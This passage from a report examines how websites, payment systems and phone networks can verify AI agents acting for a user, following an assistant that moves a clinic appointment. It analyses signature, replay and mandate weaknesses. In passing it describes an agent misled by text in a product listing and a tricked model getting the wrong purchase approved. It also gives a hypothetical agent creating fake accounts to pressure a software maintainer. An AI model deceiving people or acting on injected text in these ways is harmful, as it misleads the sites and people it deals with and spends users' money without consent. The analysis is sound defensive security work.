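- "Signature-Input" lists the parts of the request that the signature covers. Here they are the site's name, the type of request, the path, a hash of the body and the Signature-Agent entry. It also gives the time of signing (10:05 on 30 November 2026) and an expiry time one minute later. The "keyid" is a thumbprint, meaning a hash of the public key.
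- "Signature" contains the signature itself.

The clinic's server, or a company that handles its traffic, then:

1. checks the tag and the expiry time;
2. looks for keys it has already stored for assistant.example, and if it has none, downloads the operator's key directory from a fixed path on that domain;
3. picks the key whose thumbprint matches "keyid";
4. rebuilds the signed text from the request it received and tests the signature.

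The download in step 2 uses HTTPS, so agent signatures depend on web certificates. If an attacker had a false certificate for assistant.example and could redirect the clinic's traffic, he could supply a directory containing his own key. The clinic's server might be easier to fool than Ana's browser, since most server programs don't check the certificate logs.

The clinic should treat the directory's address as the agent's identity, so that sites still recognize the agent when its operator replaces its keys. But the clinic must also record which address each key came from. Suppose an attacker publishes a key on his own domain and sends the clinic a signed request that names that domain, so the clinic stores the key. He then signs a second request with the same key but writes "assistant.example" in the Signature-Agent header. If the clinic searches its stored keys by thumbprint alone, it will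 find his key, accept the signature and blame Ana's assistant for whatever he does. The real operator could not detect this, because the clinic would never contact the operator's directory.

### Leaving the path or the body unsigned

The draft requires the signature to cover little more than the site's name and the Signature-Agent entry. Covering the name stops a dishonest shop from taking a signature the assistant sent it and using it at the clinic. The other parts are optional, and leaving them out gives more freedom to anyone who copies the request:

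| Part left unsigned | What someone with a copy could do before it expires |
|---|---|
| Path | Use the signature on a different page of the clinic's site, such as the one for cancelling appointments |
| Body | Keep the page but change the new time or the deposit |
| Path, body and type of request | Send the clinic any request at all in the assistant's name |

HTTPS hides the request from ordinary eavesdroppers, but a company that handles the clinic's traffic can see it, and so might a thief who gets into the clinic's logs. A copied request alone might not be enough to change the booking if the clinic also checks Ana's login or token. But if that token works for anyone who holds it, the thief has probably copied it from the same request.

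Meunier and Major had practical reasons for requiring so little. Most automated requests only fetch a page and have no body. Hashing a large body would force an agent to hold all of it in memory before sending any. Equipment between the agent and the site may also reorder the parameters at the end of a web address, which would break a signature that covered the whole address. RFC 4474, the failed standard for signing calls, covered so much that ordinary network equipment kept breaking its signatures. Web Bot Auth avoids this problem, but its minimum signature is too weak for requests that move an appointment or pay a deposit.

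Operators can sign more of a request than the site's name. Castle's *How to authenticate OpenAI Operator requests using HTTP message signatures* reproduces a request that OpenAI's agent signed in August 2025. The signature covered the site's name, the type of request and the path, but not the body, and was valid for an hour.

### Replay and stolen keys

Even if the assistant signs everything, someone could resend an exact copy of its request. If the clinic processed both, it might charge Ana's deposit twice. The protocol's main defence is the expiry time, which Meunier and Major recommend setting no more than 24 hours ahead. Cloudflare does not check whether it has seen a request before, so it suggests about a minute, according to Rijo's *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (2026).

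An assistant can also include a random number that the site will accept only once. The site then has to store every number until the signature expires. If the site has several servers, they must share one list and update it immediately, or an attacker can send a copy of the request to each server at the same moment. For payments, it may be easier to give each order its own number and never charge for the same order twice.

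A stolen key is more serious, because the thief can sign new requests. The operator can only remove the key from its directory. No CA has certified the key, so nobody else can revoke it. The protocol has no way to notify sites that have stored the key, so each site learns of the removal only when it next downloads the directory. The draft's sample directory lets sites keep their copy for 24 hours, so a clinic that downloaded it a minute before the operator removed the key could accept the thief's requests for almost another day.

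Meunier and Major describe short signature lifetimes as the only remedy that works faster. Short lifetimes help against a copied signature, but a thief with the key can make a new signature every minute. An operator worried about key theft would do better to make sites refresh its directory more often, although its server would then have to be more reliable.

### From a proposal to an adopted draft

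Meunier (2025) told the IETF's HTTP group about the first two drafts on 14 May 2025, and Cloudflare presented the idea on its blog the next day. On 1 July, Cloudflare began accepting these signatures in its verified bots programme. In late August, it added a category for "signed agents", which, according to Cloudflare's *The age of agents*, are mostly directed by end users rather than by one company.

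The IETF approved a working group in October 2025, but the group had no document of its own until it adopted the draft on 1 September 2026. Companies were already using the protocol, Web Bot Auth, during that time. By contrast, RFC 4474 was a finished standard that hardly anyone used. Early use shows that operators and sites can make Web Bot Auth work, but it also leaves older versions in use, so sites may still receive an earlier form of the Signature-Agent header.

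OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests. Amazon's AgentCore, which other companies use to run their agents, signs browser traffic with one key for the whole service and plans to add keys for individual customers. Google signs only some of its agent's requests and calls the system experimental. Cloudflare checks signatures for the sites that use its network. The protocol does not require an agent and a site to arrange anything in advance, but an operator must register its key directory with Cloudflare before Cloudflare counts its requests as verified.

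Google advises sites to keep checking IP addresses by default and to use signatures as a supplement. The address check includes a reverse DNS lookup, which finds the domain name registered for an address. This advice makes sense while Google leaves some requests unsigned, because a site that required signatures would reject some genuine Google requests. Address checks are less useful for a small operator that rents its computers, since its addresses may belong to the cloud company.

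### A signature that does not identify Ana

A valid signature shows the clinic that someone with a key listed at assistant.example signed the request. Meunier and Major stress that it doesn't show who runs the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorized the request. If the clinic already knows which company owns the domain, it can identify the operator. Otherwise the signature gives the clinic about as much information as a domain-validated certificate gives Ana's browser. A dishonest operator can abandon a domain with a bad reputation and buy another, much as blocked telephone providers have reappeared under new names.

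The domain may not belong to the company that made the assistant. If that company runs its agents on AgentCore, the signature identifies Amazon's service. The draft lets two parties sign the same request. In its example, Alice's agent uses a remote browser run by another company. The browser's signature can cover the agent's signature, which proves that the browser forwarded the agent's signature, but not that the agent authorized the browser or that Alice authorized either of them.

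Meunier and Major leave delegation and the authentication of human users to other standards. The assistant could put an OAuth token identifying Ana in another header and sign that header too. The clinic would then know which software sent the token, but would still have to decide separately whether to accept it.

The operator could instead give each customer a different signing key, but sites could then link Ana's visits by the key's thumbprint, as they could with a long-lived instance identifier. The draft therefore recommends keys that represent a company or a role. Its example doesn't follow this advice, because the address of Alice's agent contains her name. Anyone running a personal agent on a personal domain would have the same problem.

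### Cloudflare's Hashed User ID

Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026), published on 5 November, deals with the missing user. It discusses personal agents that run on a company's computers, such as Muse and Dots, and proposes a four-level scale of user identity. Rijo's *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (2026) quotes Cloudflare's central principle, that the relationship between users and sites "must be upheld regardless of intermediation". Under this principle, the clinic should be able to recognise Ana, serve her and hold her responsible as if she had come to the site herself.

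Cloudflare argues that sites can no longer solve the problem by blocking intermediaries. A site could once ask a visitor to switch off a VPN, which hides the user's IP address, but that would not work if most visitors came through agents. According to Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026), more than half the traffic to sites on its network is already automated. That figure includes search engines and other bots, so it doesn't show how many visitors are personal agents.

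The coalition that Cloudflare announced in the November post will take years to produce standards, if it succeeds, but sites can already use a tool called the Hashed User ID. When someone logs in to the clinic's site, Cloudflare turns the login details into a code that the clinic can use in its security rules. If 500 patients use the same assistant and one account starts reserving every free slot, the clinic could block that account's code without shutting out the other 499. Cloudflare's *Account Abuse Protection* offers the feature only to large customers with its bot-management service, so a small clinic would probably not have it.

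Flanagan's worry about linking one person's activities across services provides a good test of this design. If Cloudflare simply hashed Ana's email address, the clinic and her pharmacy would get the same code and could match their records. Cloudflare makes each code unique to one site. One way to do this is to add a secret key for each site:

clinic's code = H(K₁, "ana@mail.example")

pharmacy's code = H(K₂, "ana@mail.example")

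The two codes have nothing visible in common, so companies that exchanged only codes could not tell that they shared a customer. This protects Ana if, for example, the clinic sends its security logs to an outside analyst. It protects her much less from the clinic and the pharmacy, because both have her email address and could compare that.

Cloudflare could also link Ana's visits, since it generates the codes as logins pass through its network, which serves many sites. That risk existed before the Hashed User ID, but the feature doesn't remove it. The site's owner decides whether to turn the feature on, so Ana may never know about it.

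The code identifies Ana's account rather than Ana herself. A thief with her password would get the same code, and so would an assistant she had stopped using but not locked out. Together with a Web Bot Auth signature, the code would let the clinic record "this operator's agent, in this account", but the clinic still could not see what Ana had allowed the agent to do. The code also doesn't help when an agent hasn't logged in, for instance when it is only looking for a clinic with a free slot.

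Cloudflare and several browser makers proposed Private Access Control Tokens for such visitors in June 2026. Cloudflare's *Building an open Agentic Internet* explains that a site which already knows a person, perhaps from past purchases, could issue the tokens. Another site would then learn that the visitor deserved some trust. In theory, that site would not learn who the user was, who had vouched for them or which other sites they had visited (TechSpot, 2026). This does better on Flanagan's test, but because the tokens hide the user's identity, the clinic could not use them to learn whose appointment to move.

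### Agents that do not identify themselves

Operators can also decline to sign. In *Our response to the OpenAI-led open letter on cyber defense*, the bot-protection vendor Arkose Labs divides agents into those that identify themselves, well-meaning ones that don't, and malicious ones. It puts Muse and an agent from the startup Instinct in the second group. If that is right, one of the most popular personal agents does not identify itself to the sites it visits. Amazon evidently recognised Muse anyway, since it showed Muse's users a notice refusing access.

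Software that runs in Ana's own browser is harder to recognise. It uses her network address, her cookies and a genuine copy of Chrome, so its requests may differ from hers only in speed or rhythm. Signing would not work well here either. If the operator put a signing key on every customer's computer, any customer could copy it and sign as the operator. The operator could instead route the requests through its own servers and sign them there, but it would then see everything Ana did.

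Some operators also deny that they need to identify themselves as bots. In August 2025 the AI search company Perplexity (2025) answered criticism from Cloudflare by arguing that its assistant works like a human assistant and is fundamentally different from a bot, because it fetches a page only when a user asks for something.

A court has since accepted a similar argument in a dispute over shopping. Perplexity's browser, Comet, contains an agent that can buy things on Amazon for its user. Amazon's public dispute with Perplexity began in November 2025, according to *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* (Campbell, 2026). Amazon won a preliminary injunction, a temporary ban while the case continues, but the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, lifted it on 4 August 2026. Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot* reports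 that the judges thought Amazon unlikely to prove that Perplexity's tool had "accessed" its servers in violation of computer hacking laws. In their view, the user accesses the site through the agent.

The judges also thought a ban would "impair consumer choice" (quoted in MediaPost, *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*, 2026). Amazon asked the full court to reconsider and called the tool "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). On 10 September the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The lawsuit did not end with the injunction, as Begeek's *Perplexity force Amazon à accepter une nouvelle réalité du web* (2026) noted after the August ruling.

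The judges who lifted the injunction against Perplexity's shopping agent were only predicting who would win on one claim, so Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, goes too far in concluding that no statute lets retailers bar such agents. Lifting the injunction also didn't oblige Amazon to let agents in, and Amazon turned Muse away after the August ruling. Still, if the law treats Ana as the visitor, an operator may see less reason to disclose that its software is making the requests.

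An agent may also invent the people it appears to represent. For example, an agent asked to get a change accepted into a public software project could create several accounts under different names and use them to press the maintainer to agree.

Neither of Cloudflare's methods would help the maintainer much. An agent pretending to be several people has no reason to sign as one agent. Hashed User IDs would give each fake account a different code, so blocking one would leave the others active. The maintainer would need evidence that a real person was behind each account, or that one program controlled them all.

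### What a missing signature means

A site might be tempted to treat every unsigned request as suspicious. Some invented figures show when that would be reasonable. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 requests are malicious and none of those are signed. The share of unsigned requests that are malicious then depends on how many honest visitors sign:

| Honest requests that are signed | Unsigned honest requests | Unsigned malicious requests | Malicious share of unsigned requests |
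|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 810 | 100 | 11% |
| 50% | 450 | 100 | 18% |
| 95% | 45 | 100 | 69% |

In the first row, a missing signature raises the risk only from 10% to 11%. Telephone companies have the same difficulty, because nearly half the calls in TransNexus's latest figures arrived unsigned. The web is probably much closer to the first row than the last, because people browsing for themselves do not sign their requests, and neither do many honest agents. Meunier and Major therefore say that a site learns nothing about a sender from a missing signature, including whether it is a human or a machine.

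Chrome could label unencrypted pages "Not secure" because so many sites already used HTTPS, and the label gave the rest a reason to switch. Signing requests may get an operator's agents better treatment from some sites, but it also makes them easier for Amazon or Resy to block.

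## Signed permission for a single purchase, 2025–2026

A shop loses a sale if it turns away an agent, but it may have to refund the money if it accepts one. If Ana tells her bank that she never agreed to the clinic's deposit, then Ana, the clinic, the bank or the assistant's operator will lose 40 euros. Telephone carriers earned money from bad calls while the people who answered bore the losses. Payment firms also earn more when more transactions go through, but a bank can often reverse a disputed card purchase, leaving a business that took part in it with the loss. These firms therefore had a reason to start working out early what an agent's permission should look like.

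Google published its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* raises the question of who is accountable for a mistaken purchase: the user, the agent's developer, the merchant, the bank that issued the card, or a company that processed the payment. According to the documentation, banks may hesitate to approve agents' payments until this question has an answer. Version 0.2 followed in April 2026, and the FIDO Alliance is now turning the protocol into a formal standard.

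### Approving the deposit on the spot

AP2 relies on mandates, which are signed records of what a principal has allowed an agent to buy. If Ana is available to approve the deposit herself, the purchase goes like this:

1. The assistant picks the Thursday slot, and the clinic's server sends back a signed checkout that lists the appointment, the branch and the price.
2. The assistant asks Ana's credential provider, such as a digital wallet, which cards it may use, and chooses one.
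3. It drafts two mandates, one for the clinic and one for the payment companies, and sends them to an approval screen.
4. Ana reads the details and confirms with her fingerprint, and the software behind the screen signs both mandates.
5. The credential provider checks the Payment Mandate and issues a payment token for this purchase.
6. The assistant gives the clinic the token and the Checkout Mandate. The clinic checks that the mandate matches its own checkout.
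7. The clinic's payment processor checks that the token belongs to the same checkout and takes the payment. The clinic and the processor each return a signed receipt.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* forbids using a language model to run the approval screen, because a tricked model could show Ana one purchase and have her sign another. Leaving out the signatures and some optional fields, the two mandates might contain:

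```
Checkout Mandate, for the clinic
{
  "vct": "mandate.checkout.1",
  "checkout_jwt": "eyJhbGciOi...",
  "checkout_hash": "q7LwT2..."
}

Payment Mandate, for the payment companies
{
  "vct": "mandate.payment.1",
  "transaction_id": "q7LwT2...",
  "payee": {"id": "clinic-17", "name": "Ana's clinic"},
  "payment_amount": {"amount": 4000, "currency": "EUR"},
  "payment_instrument": {"id": "card-1", "type": "card"}
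}
```

The "checkout_jwt" field holds the clinic's signed checkout, and "checkout_hash" holds its hash. The same hash appears in the Payment Mandate as "transaction_id", which ties the payment to this checkout. If somebody changed the branch or the price afterwards, the checkout's hash would no longer match the one in the Payment Mandate.

The payment network can see the clinic's name, the card and the amount (4,000 cents), but not which appointment Ana is paying for. A plain hash might not hide the appointment well, because the clinic has a limited number of free slots each week and a curious firm could hash each possible checkout until one matched. AP2 therefore requires the clinic to use a signature method that includes a random number, or to add a random number separately, which makes this guessing impractical.

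Ana's approval can reach the clinic in two ways. She may have a credential from an issuer the clinic trusts, such as her bank, and sign with that credential's key. Otherwise the operator signs with its own key after she taps "approve". The second method is simpler for Ana, but the clinic then has only the operator's word that she saw the screen, and it has to decide whether to trust each operator.

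### Allowing a purchase in advance

Ana may be at work when the clinic releases a slot. In that case she approves "open" mandates beforehand, which contain limits instead of a finished basket:

| Type of limit | What Ana approves |
|---|---|
| Merchant | Her clinic |
| Items | One deposit, for a Thursday or Friday afternoon slot at her usual branch |
| Amount | At most 40 euros |
| Expiry | Friday 18:00 |

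Like a DPoP token, the open mandates are tied to the assistant's key, so a stolen copy is useless by itself. When a slot appears, the assistant signs "closed" mandates for that purchase and presents them with the open ones. The clinic checks the basket against the limits on merchant and items, and the payment companies check the limits on the payment. A verifier that doesn't recognise a type of limit must refuse. The clinic can also ask that Ana approve the purchase herself.

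This would have prevented the booking at the wrong branch, as long as the clinic's item codes distinguish between branches. AP2 also lets the assistant reveal only the limits a verifier needs. If Ana had approved three clinics, each would see its own name and not the other two.

The assistant drafts the limits, so Ana still has to notice if it has misunderstood her. Developers can also get the limits wrong, because AP2 defines the amount limit in whole cents but gives 100.50 as an example, and it states no unit for the overall budget. If two companies interpret the units differently, Ana's 40-euro limit could become 40 cents or 4,000 euros.

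### What the other payment schemes prove

Other companies have started with different parts of the purchase. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, which builds on Web Bot Auth, authenticates agents to merchants, while the Agentic Commerce Protocol from OpenAI and Stripe standardizes the checkout (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026, *Provable Authority*). Stripe limits its tokens for such purchases to one seller and a maximum amount. Mastercard's Agent Pay gives registered agents substitute card numbers. Mastercard also has a record called Verifiable Intent, which *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) describes as proof for settling disputes rather than a means of preventing them.

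| Scheme | What it mainly establishes | For whom |
|---|---|---|
| AP2 Checkout Mandate | The user approved this basket, or limits that cover it | The merchant |
| AP2 Payment Mandate | The user approved this payment, or limits that cover it | The credential provider, card network and payment processor |
| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | The request comes from a recognised agent | The merchant |
| Mastercard's Verifiable Intent | What the user had authorized | Whoever settles a dispute |
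| Agentic Commerce Protocol with Stripe's token | The agent may charge this seller's order, up to a maximum | The merchant and its payment provider |

A shop could use several of these protocols together. Visa, Mastercard and the payment company Ant International are working to make their agent protocols interoperable (McConvey, 2026, *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*). PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) advises merchants not to wait for a single winning protocol, because there probably won't be one.

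In the meantime, many purchases will have no mandate. Google's wider shopping standard, the Universal Commerce Protocol, treats AP2 mandates as an optional extension, which is activated only if both the business and the agent's platform support it. As of October 2026, the parties to a card payment did not routinely exchange information about what a consumer had authorized an agent to do. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that EMVCo, the card networks' joint standards body, is developing a way for them to do so.

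### Using one mandate twice

Someone can replay a genuine mandate, just as they can replay a signed web request. The assistant might do this by accident if it retried a payment, and a thief who found the mandate in a software log could present it to another merchant that uses the same payment processor.

In *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026), Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay studied both problems in AP2's first version. They found that it required signatures and expiry dates but did not require anyone to reject a mandate that had already been used, or to check at the time of payment that a mandate had reached the intended merchant.

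They proposed a verifier that sits in front of the merchant and makes two extra checks. The mandate contains a hash of its context:

context = H(task, agent, merchant, scope)

The verifier calculates this again from the request it has actually received, and rejects the mandate if the results differ. The mandate also contains a single-use random number. Lan and colleagues simulated attacks on four versions of the verifier:

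| Checks made | Same mandate, same purchase again | Same mandate, different merchant or task |
|---|---|---|
| Signature and expiry only | Accepted | Accepted |
| Adding the context check | Accepted | Stopped |
| Adding single use | Stopped | Accepted |
| Adding both | Stopped | Stopped |

A single-use limit alone fails in the last column because a thief may present the mandate before Ana's assistant does. The verifier then has no reason to refuse it, because the mandate has not been used before.

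The full verifier stopped all of the attacks and the basic one stopped none, but the basic version lacked the checks that the attacks were designed to test, which makes the difference less impressive. The timing results are more informative. At 10,000 simulated transactions a second, verification took about 3.8 milliseconds on average. About 2.5 of those were spent checking the signature, which any verifier has to do, so the extra protection added only about 1.3 milliseconds.

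Version 0.2 of AP2 added defences against replay. A closed Payment Mandate now names the payee and contains the checkout's hash, so it should fail at another shop. To prevent double spending, AP2 tells the agent not to sign a second overlapping mandate until it has a receipt rejecting the first. Payment companies are allowed, but not required, to refuse overlapping mandates. The main defence therefore relies on the agent, which is odd because the same documentation tells developers to treat every agent as a potential attacker. The documentation suggests letting ordinary software, rather than the model, control the agent's key. This would help if somebody tricked the model, but not if the operator were dishonest.

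*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) lists 48 threats to version 0.2 and rates eight of them high in at least one setup. The number rated high depends partly on judgement. The researchers averaged a standard severity score with a score for features such as autonomy, then reduced the result slightly because nobody had seen the attacks in real use. Misleading an agent before it drafts a mandate scored 7.2, just above the 7.0 threshold for a high rating.

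That threat is still the hardest to remove with signatures. Louck and colleagues found that ordinary text in a product listing could lead an agent to a correctly signed basket that didn't match the user's request. Ana's limits would cap what such a mistake could cost her but could not ensure that she got what she wanted.

### Two 30-euro purchases under a 40-euro limit

A mandate used only once, and at the right merchant, may no longer be valid. Blackburn and colleagues, all executives of the identity and payments company ChainIT, argue that permission must also be current and within any cumulative limit at the time of payment. Their paper describes a product design and reports no tests, but both requirements are sound.

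The verifier can learn of a cancellation only through a live check or a recent signed statement that the permission still holds. ChainIT would accept an older statement for a small payment to a familiar payee and require a live check for a new payee or a large sum. AP2 instead recommends the shortest practical expiry and leaves the agent's operator mostly responsible for managing active mandates.

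Cumulative limits can fail even if nobody has cancelled anything. Suppose Ana allows her assistant to spend 40 euros in total at the clinic this week. The assistant runs two jobs at once, one to book physiotherapy and one to book a vaccination, and each needs a 30-euro deposit:

| Step | Physiotherapy | Vaccination | Total on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Verifier reads the total: 0 | | 0 |
| 2 | | Verifier reads the total: 0 | 0 |
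| 3 | 0 + 30 is within 40, so it approves and adds 30 | | 30 |
| 4 | | 0 + 30 is within 40, so it approves and adds 30 | 60 |

Both purchases pass, and Ana has spent 60 euros. Accepting each mandate only once would not have prevented this, because the purchases used two mandates with different random numbers.

The remedy is to reserve the money before approving anything. The verifier tests whether

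spent + reserved + new purchase ≤ limit

and, if so, adds the new purchase to the reserved amount in the same indivisible step. For physiotherapy the sum is 0 + 0 + 30 = 30, so the verifier reserves 30 euros. For the vaccination it is 0 + 30 + 30 = 60, and the verifier refuses. Once the clinic has taken the first payment, the verifier moves the 30 euros from "reserved" to "spent". If the payment definitely failed, it releases them. If it simply got no answer, it should keep the reservation until it finds out, because the payment may have gone through.

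AP2 has a budget limit for repeated purchases, with the verifier keeping a running total. But it describes adding the amount after approval, so the gap shown in the table remains unless developers combine the two steps. Reservation also needs a single record of the total. If the assistant paid one deposit with a card from Ana's bank and the other with a card from another bank, each bank might see only 30 euros.

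### Who pays when an agent exceeds its mandate

The card networks' rules, the parties' contracts and national law determine who bears the loss. AP2 provides evidence to help the networks decide, but leaves the procedure for resolving disputes outside its scope. European Union law generally requires a bank to refund a payment that its customer did not authorize, so the outcome of a dispute may depend on whether Ana's permission covered the purchase.

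The mandates would help more in some disputes than in others. If the clinic accepted a 60-euro deposit under a single-purchase limit of 40, the records would show that somebody failed to check the limit. If two 30-euro deposits together exceeded a budget, each would look correct by itself, and the records might not settle who should have kept the total. If the assistant stayed within every limit but bought the wrong thing, the signed record would probably count against Ana, even if a misleading listing had caused the mistake.

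The evidence is weakest when the operator signed on Ana's behalf. If she said that the approval screen never appeared, the proof that it did would come from the company she was blaming.

None of this has been tried much in practice. Aviv and colleagues found no complete public AP2 deployment to examine in August 2026, so they built their own. Google's sample agents use mock payment providers. Muse's users already shop through their agents, but it isn't clear whether any of those purchases carried a mandate. The research so far comes from simulations and test systems, which can show whether a verifier rejects a bad mandate but not how a bank would treat a customer who disputes a valid one.

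## Agents that make telephone calls, 2018–2026

When Ana's assistant calls to confirm her new appointment, the receptionist has only the number on her screen, the voice, and what the assistant says. She can't inspect a mandate or a token over the phone.

At Google's developer conference in May 2018, the company's chief executive played recordings of a system called Duplex phoning a hair salon and a restaurant. Fortune (2018) reported that the people who answered apparently did not know they were talking to software. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci called this "horrifying" and objected particularly to the "ummm" and "aaah" that Google had added to the speech.

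Those sounds may also have had an innocent use. An expert interviewed for Scientific American's *So, Umm, Google Duplex's Chatter Is Not Quite Human* said that people repeat themselves when a system responds too slowly, because they think it didn't hear them. A well-timed "um" can prevent that, but it also makes the listener more confident that a person is on the line.

Google promised within days to build disclosure into Duplex. When the company began testing it with real businesses, calls opened with words like "Hi, I'm the Google Assistant, calling to make a reservation for a client", according to Scientific American.

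A restaurant hears in that greeting that the caller is software, that Google runs it and that a customer sent it. The restaurant can't verify any of this, but it risks little more than an empty table. A clinic risks more, because a stranger's software could use the same greeting with Ana's name in it. Disclosing that a caller is software doesn't prove that it has Ana's authority, and lawmakers have dealt almost entirely with disclosure.

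### Rules on artificial voices

In February 2024 the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, the main American law on robocalls (MS Law Group, *FCC Makes It Official*). The Act generally forbids calling homes to deliver a message in an artificial or prerecorded voice unless the person called has consented. It sets similar limits on calls to mobile phones. If the clinic used an AI voice to call Ana's mobile, it would normally need her consent.

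The ruling gives the clinic less protection when Ana's assistant calls, because these limits mainly cover homes and mobile phones rather than office landlines. It also didn't require callers to disclose that a voice is AI.

The FCC proposed such a requirement later in 2024. Akin Gump's *FCC Continues Focus on AI, Targeting Robocalls and Political Advertisements* lists its main parts. Callers would have to disclose an AI-generated voice at the start of the call, and anyone asking for consent to artificial voices would have to say that these may include AI-generated voices. People with disabilities who use AI to speak on the phone would be exempt from the limits on artificial voices.

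The proposal had not become a binding rule by May 2026, according to Shankaran (2026), the founder of a company that sells AI phone agents. The Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* describes a bill in Congress that would also require disclosure when a robocall uses AI to emulate a human. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in January 2027.

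On 31 August 2026 the Club for Growth, a conservative group, asked the FCC to let political organisations use artificial voices in unsolicited calls to mobile phones. The group argued that this would help such organisations reach voters in more languages, while critics feared many misleading calls just before the midterm elections (Swenson (2026), in *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms*). An FCC spokesperson said in October that the agency had no plans to issue an order on the request, according to EconoTimes' *Schumer Urges FCC to Reject AI Political Calls as Comment Period Closes* (2026).

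The European Union's AI Act goes further. Since 2 August 2026, it has required companies to design AI systems so that people who interact with them know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. This should cover an assistant that phones a clinic. Since 2019, a narrower California law has prohibited using a bot to deceive someone about its artificial identity in order to make a sale or influence a vote. Shankaran warns businesses that this law may apply to AI phone agents, but as enacted it covers bots that communicate "online", so it is doubtful that it applies to an ordinary phone call.

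None of these rules would let the clinic verify whether Ana had sent the caller. A fraudster could obey them all by saying "I'm an AI assistant calling for Ana". If a human contractor placed the call, as has happened with Muse, a duty to disclose AI might not apply.

### What the number and the voice prove

If the clinic is again in Philadelphia, where telephone companies sign calls, a call from a number that the assistant's operator rents may arrive with an A attestation. The attestation covers only the number, so the clinic still doesn't know whether the voice is software or what Ana has authorized.

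If the call showed Ana's own number, as Google's Call for Me would, the receptionist could at least match it to her patient record, but might then mistake the assistant for Ana.

If the receptionist has known Ana for years, she might rely on Ana's voice instead, but cloning software has made that unsafe. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2025), Barrington, Cooper and Farid found that listeners judged a clone and the real speaker to be the same person about 80% of the time. The listeners recognised a cloned voice as AI-generated only about 60% of the time, when guessing would be right half the time.

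Voice-recognition systems have a related weakness. They convert a caller's speech into a list of numbers and accept the caller if the list is close enough to a stored one. A good clone reproduces the features the system measures, so it may pass too. The system can add a separate test for synthetic speech, but that test has to be updated for each new generation of cloning software.

Even a perfect test for synthetic speech would not show the clinic whether Ana had approved the change of appointment. It would flag her real assistant and a fraudster's software alike, along with any patient who speaks through a computer because of a disability. Ana might also choose to give her assistant a copy of her own voice, but the receptionist could not conclude from her approval of the clone that she had approved the change.

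### Lending someone a telephone number

A delegate certificate gives better evidence about the number. Peterson, in *Secure Telephone Identity Revisited (STIR) Certificate Delegation*, explains how a company with a certificate for some telephone numbers can issue another party a certificate for some or all of them. In his example, a company with the thousand numbers from 212-555-1000 to 212-555-1999 issues one certificate for the hundred numbers from 1500 to 1599 and another for 1824 alone. If the company permits it, the recipients can delegate further, but they can never add numbers, so this is a form of attenuation.

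Suppose Ana wants her assistant's calls to show her own number. Her mobile company could issue the operator a certificate for that number alone. The operator could then place the call through any provider and sign it with the delegated key. The clinic's telephone company would:

1. download the operator's certificate and those above it in the chain;
2. check that each certificate covers no more numbers than the one above it;
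3. check that the chain leads to an authority it trusts;
4. confirm that Ana's number falls within the operator's certificate, and verify the signature on the call.

Without this system, the operator's provider may have to sign for a number that its own certificate doesn't cover. Peterson warns that this is hard to distinguish from malicious spoofing. He also suggests certificates that expire quickly and renew automatically, so Ana's mobile company could end the arrangement by stopping the renewals.

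The second step may be difficult because telephone companies' certificates usually don't list numbers. Someone has to consult an industry database to find out whether Ana's number belongs to the company, and Peterson notes that some countries may have no such database. Checking when the certificate is issued avoids delaying the call, but the number could later move to another company.

In the United States, a provider may hire someone else to sign its calls, but FCC rules require the signature to use the provider's own certificate. The operator's signature would therefore probably have to accompany the provider's rather than replace it.

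A delegate certificate also does not specify the purpose of a call, so the operator could display Ana's number when calling her bank as easily as when calling her clinic.

### A signed name and reason for the call

Rich Call Data adds the missing description. It is an extension to the signed token that travels with a call, and Wendt and Peterson, in *Personal Assertion Token (PASSporT) Extension for Rich Call Data*, define fields for the caller's name, a logo, an alternative number and a reason for calling. For a call from the assistant's own number, the token might contain:

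```
{
  "crn": "Move a patient's appointment",
  "dest": {"tn": ["12155550142"]},
  "iat": 1796050800,
  "orig": {"tn": "12155550199"},
  "rcd": {"nam": "Example Assistant"}
}
```

The "crn" field holds the call reason and "nam" holds the caller's name. If the clinic's telephone system can display them, the receptionist sees who claims to be calling, and why, before she picks up.

A signed name can still be false, so Wendt and Peterson allow the issuer of a certificate to limit what its holder can sign. If someone has vetted the operator as "Example Assistant", its certificate can permit only that name, so the operator could not present itself as Ana's bank. The issuer can restrict call reasons in the same way.

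Another company, such as a business directory, can sign the name. Its token must identify the signer, and the clinic's provider may use the token only if a separate signature shows that the calling number is genuine. Otherwise a fraudster could fake a well-known firm's number and attach a real token with the firm's name.

Rich Call Data has no field for the person the caller represents. The operator could write "Example Assistant, for Ana" as the name, but the clinic would again have to trust the operator's claim that the assistant was calling for Ana.

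In October 2025 the FCC proposed rules that would make verified names more common (*Improving Verification and Presentation of Caller Identification Information*). Under the two main requirements, a provider that tells the recipient a call has an A attestation would also have to show the caller's verified name, and the provider where the call starts would have to take reasonable measures to check any name it sends (TransNexus, *FCC adopts proposed rules for presentation of caller name*).

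A provider could avoid having to display names under the first requirement by never displaying attestations. The proposal was still pending when the FCC published its May 2026 notice. Even if adopted, it would at best tell the receptionist which company was calling. EV certificates already did this for websites, and Carroll's "Stripe, Inc" showed that a verified name can still mislead.

### Ringing Ana back

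The clinic can hang up and call the number in Ana's record instead of relying on the incoming call. A false caller ID then doesn't help a fraudster, because the network connects the new call to Ana's actual number. If she answers, the receptionist can ask whether she wants Thursday at three.

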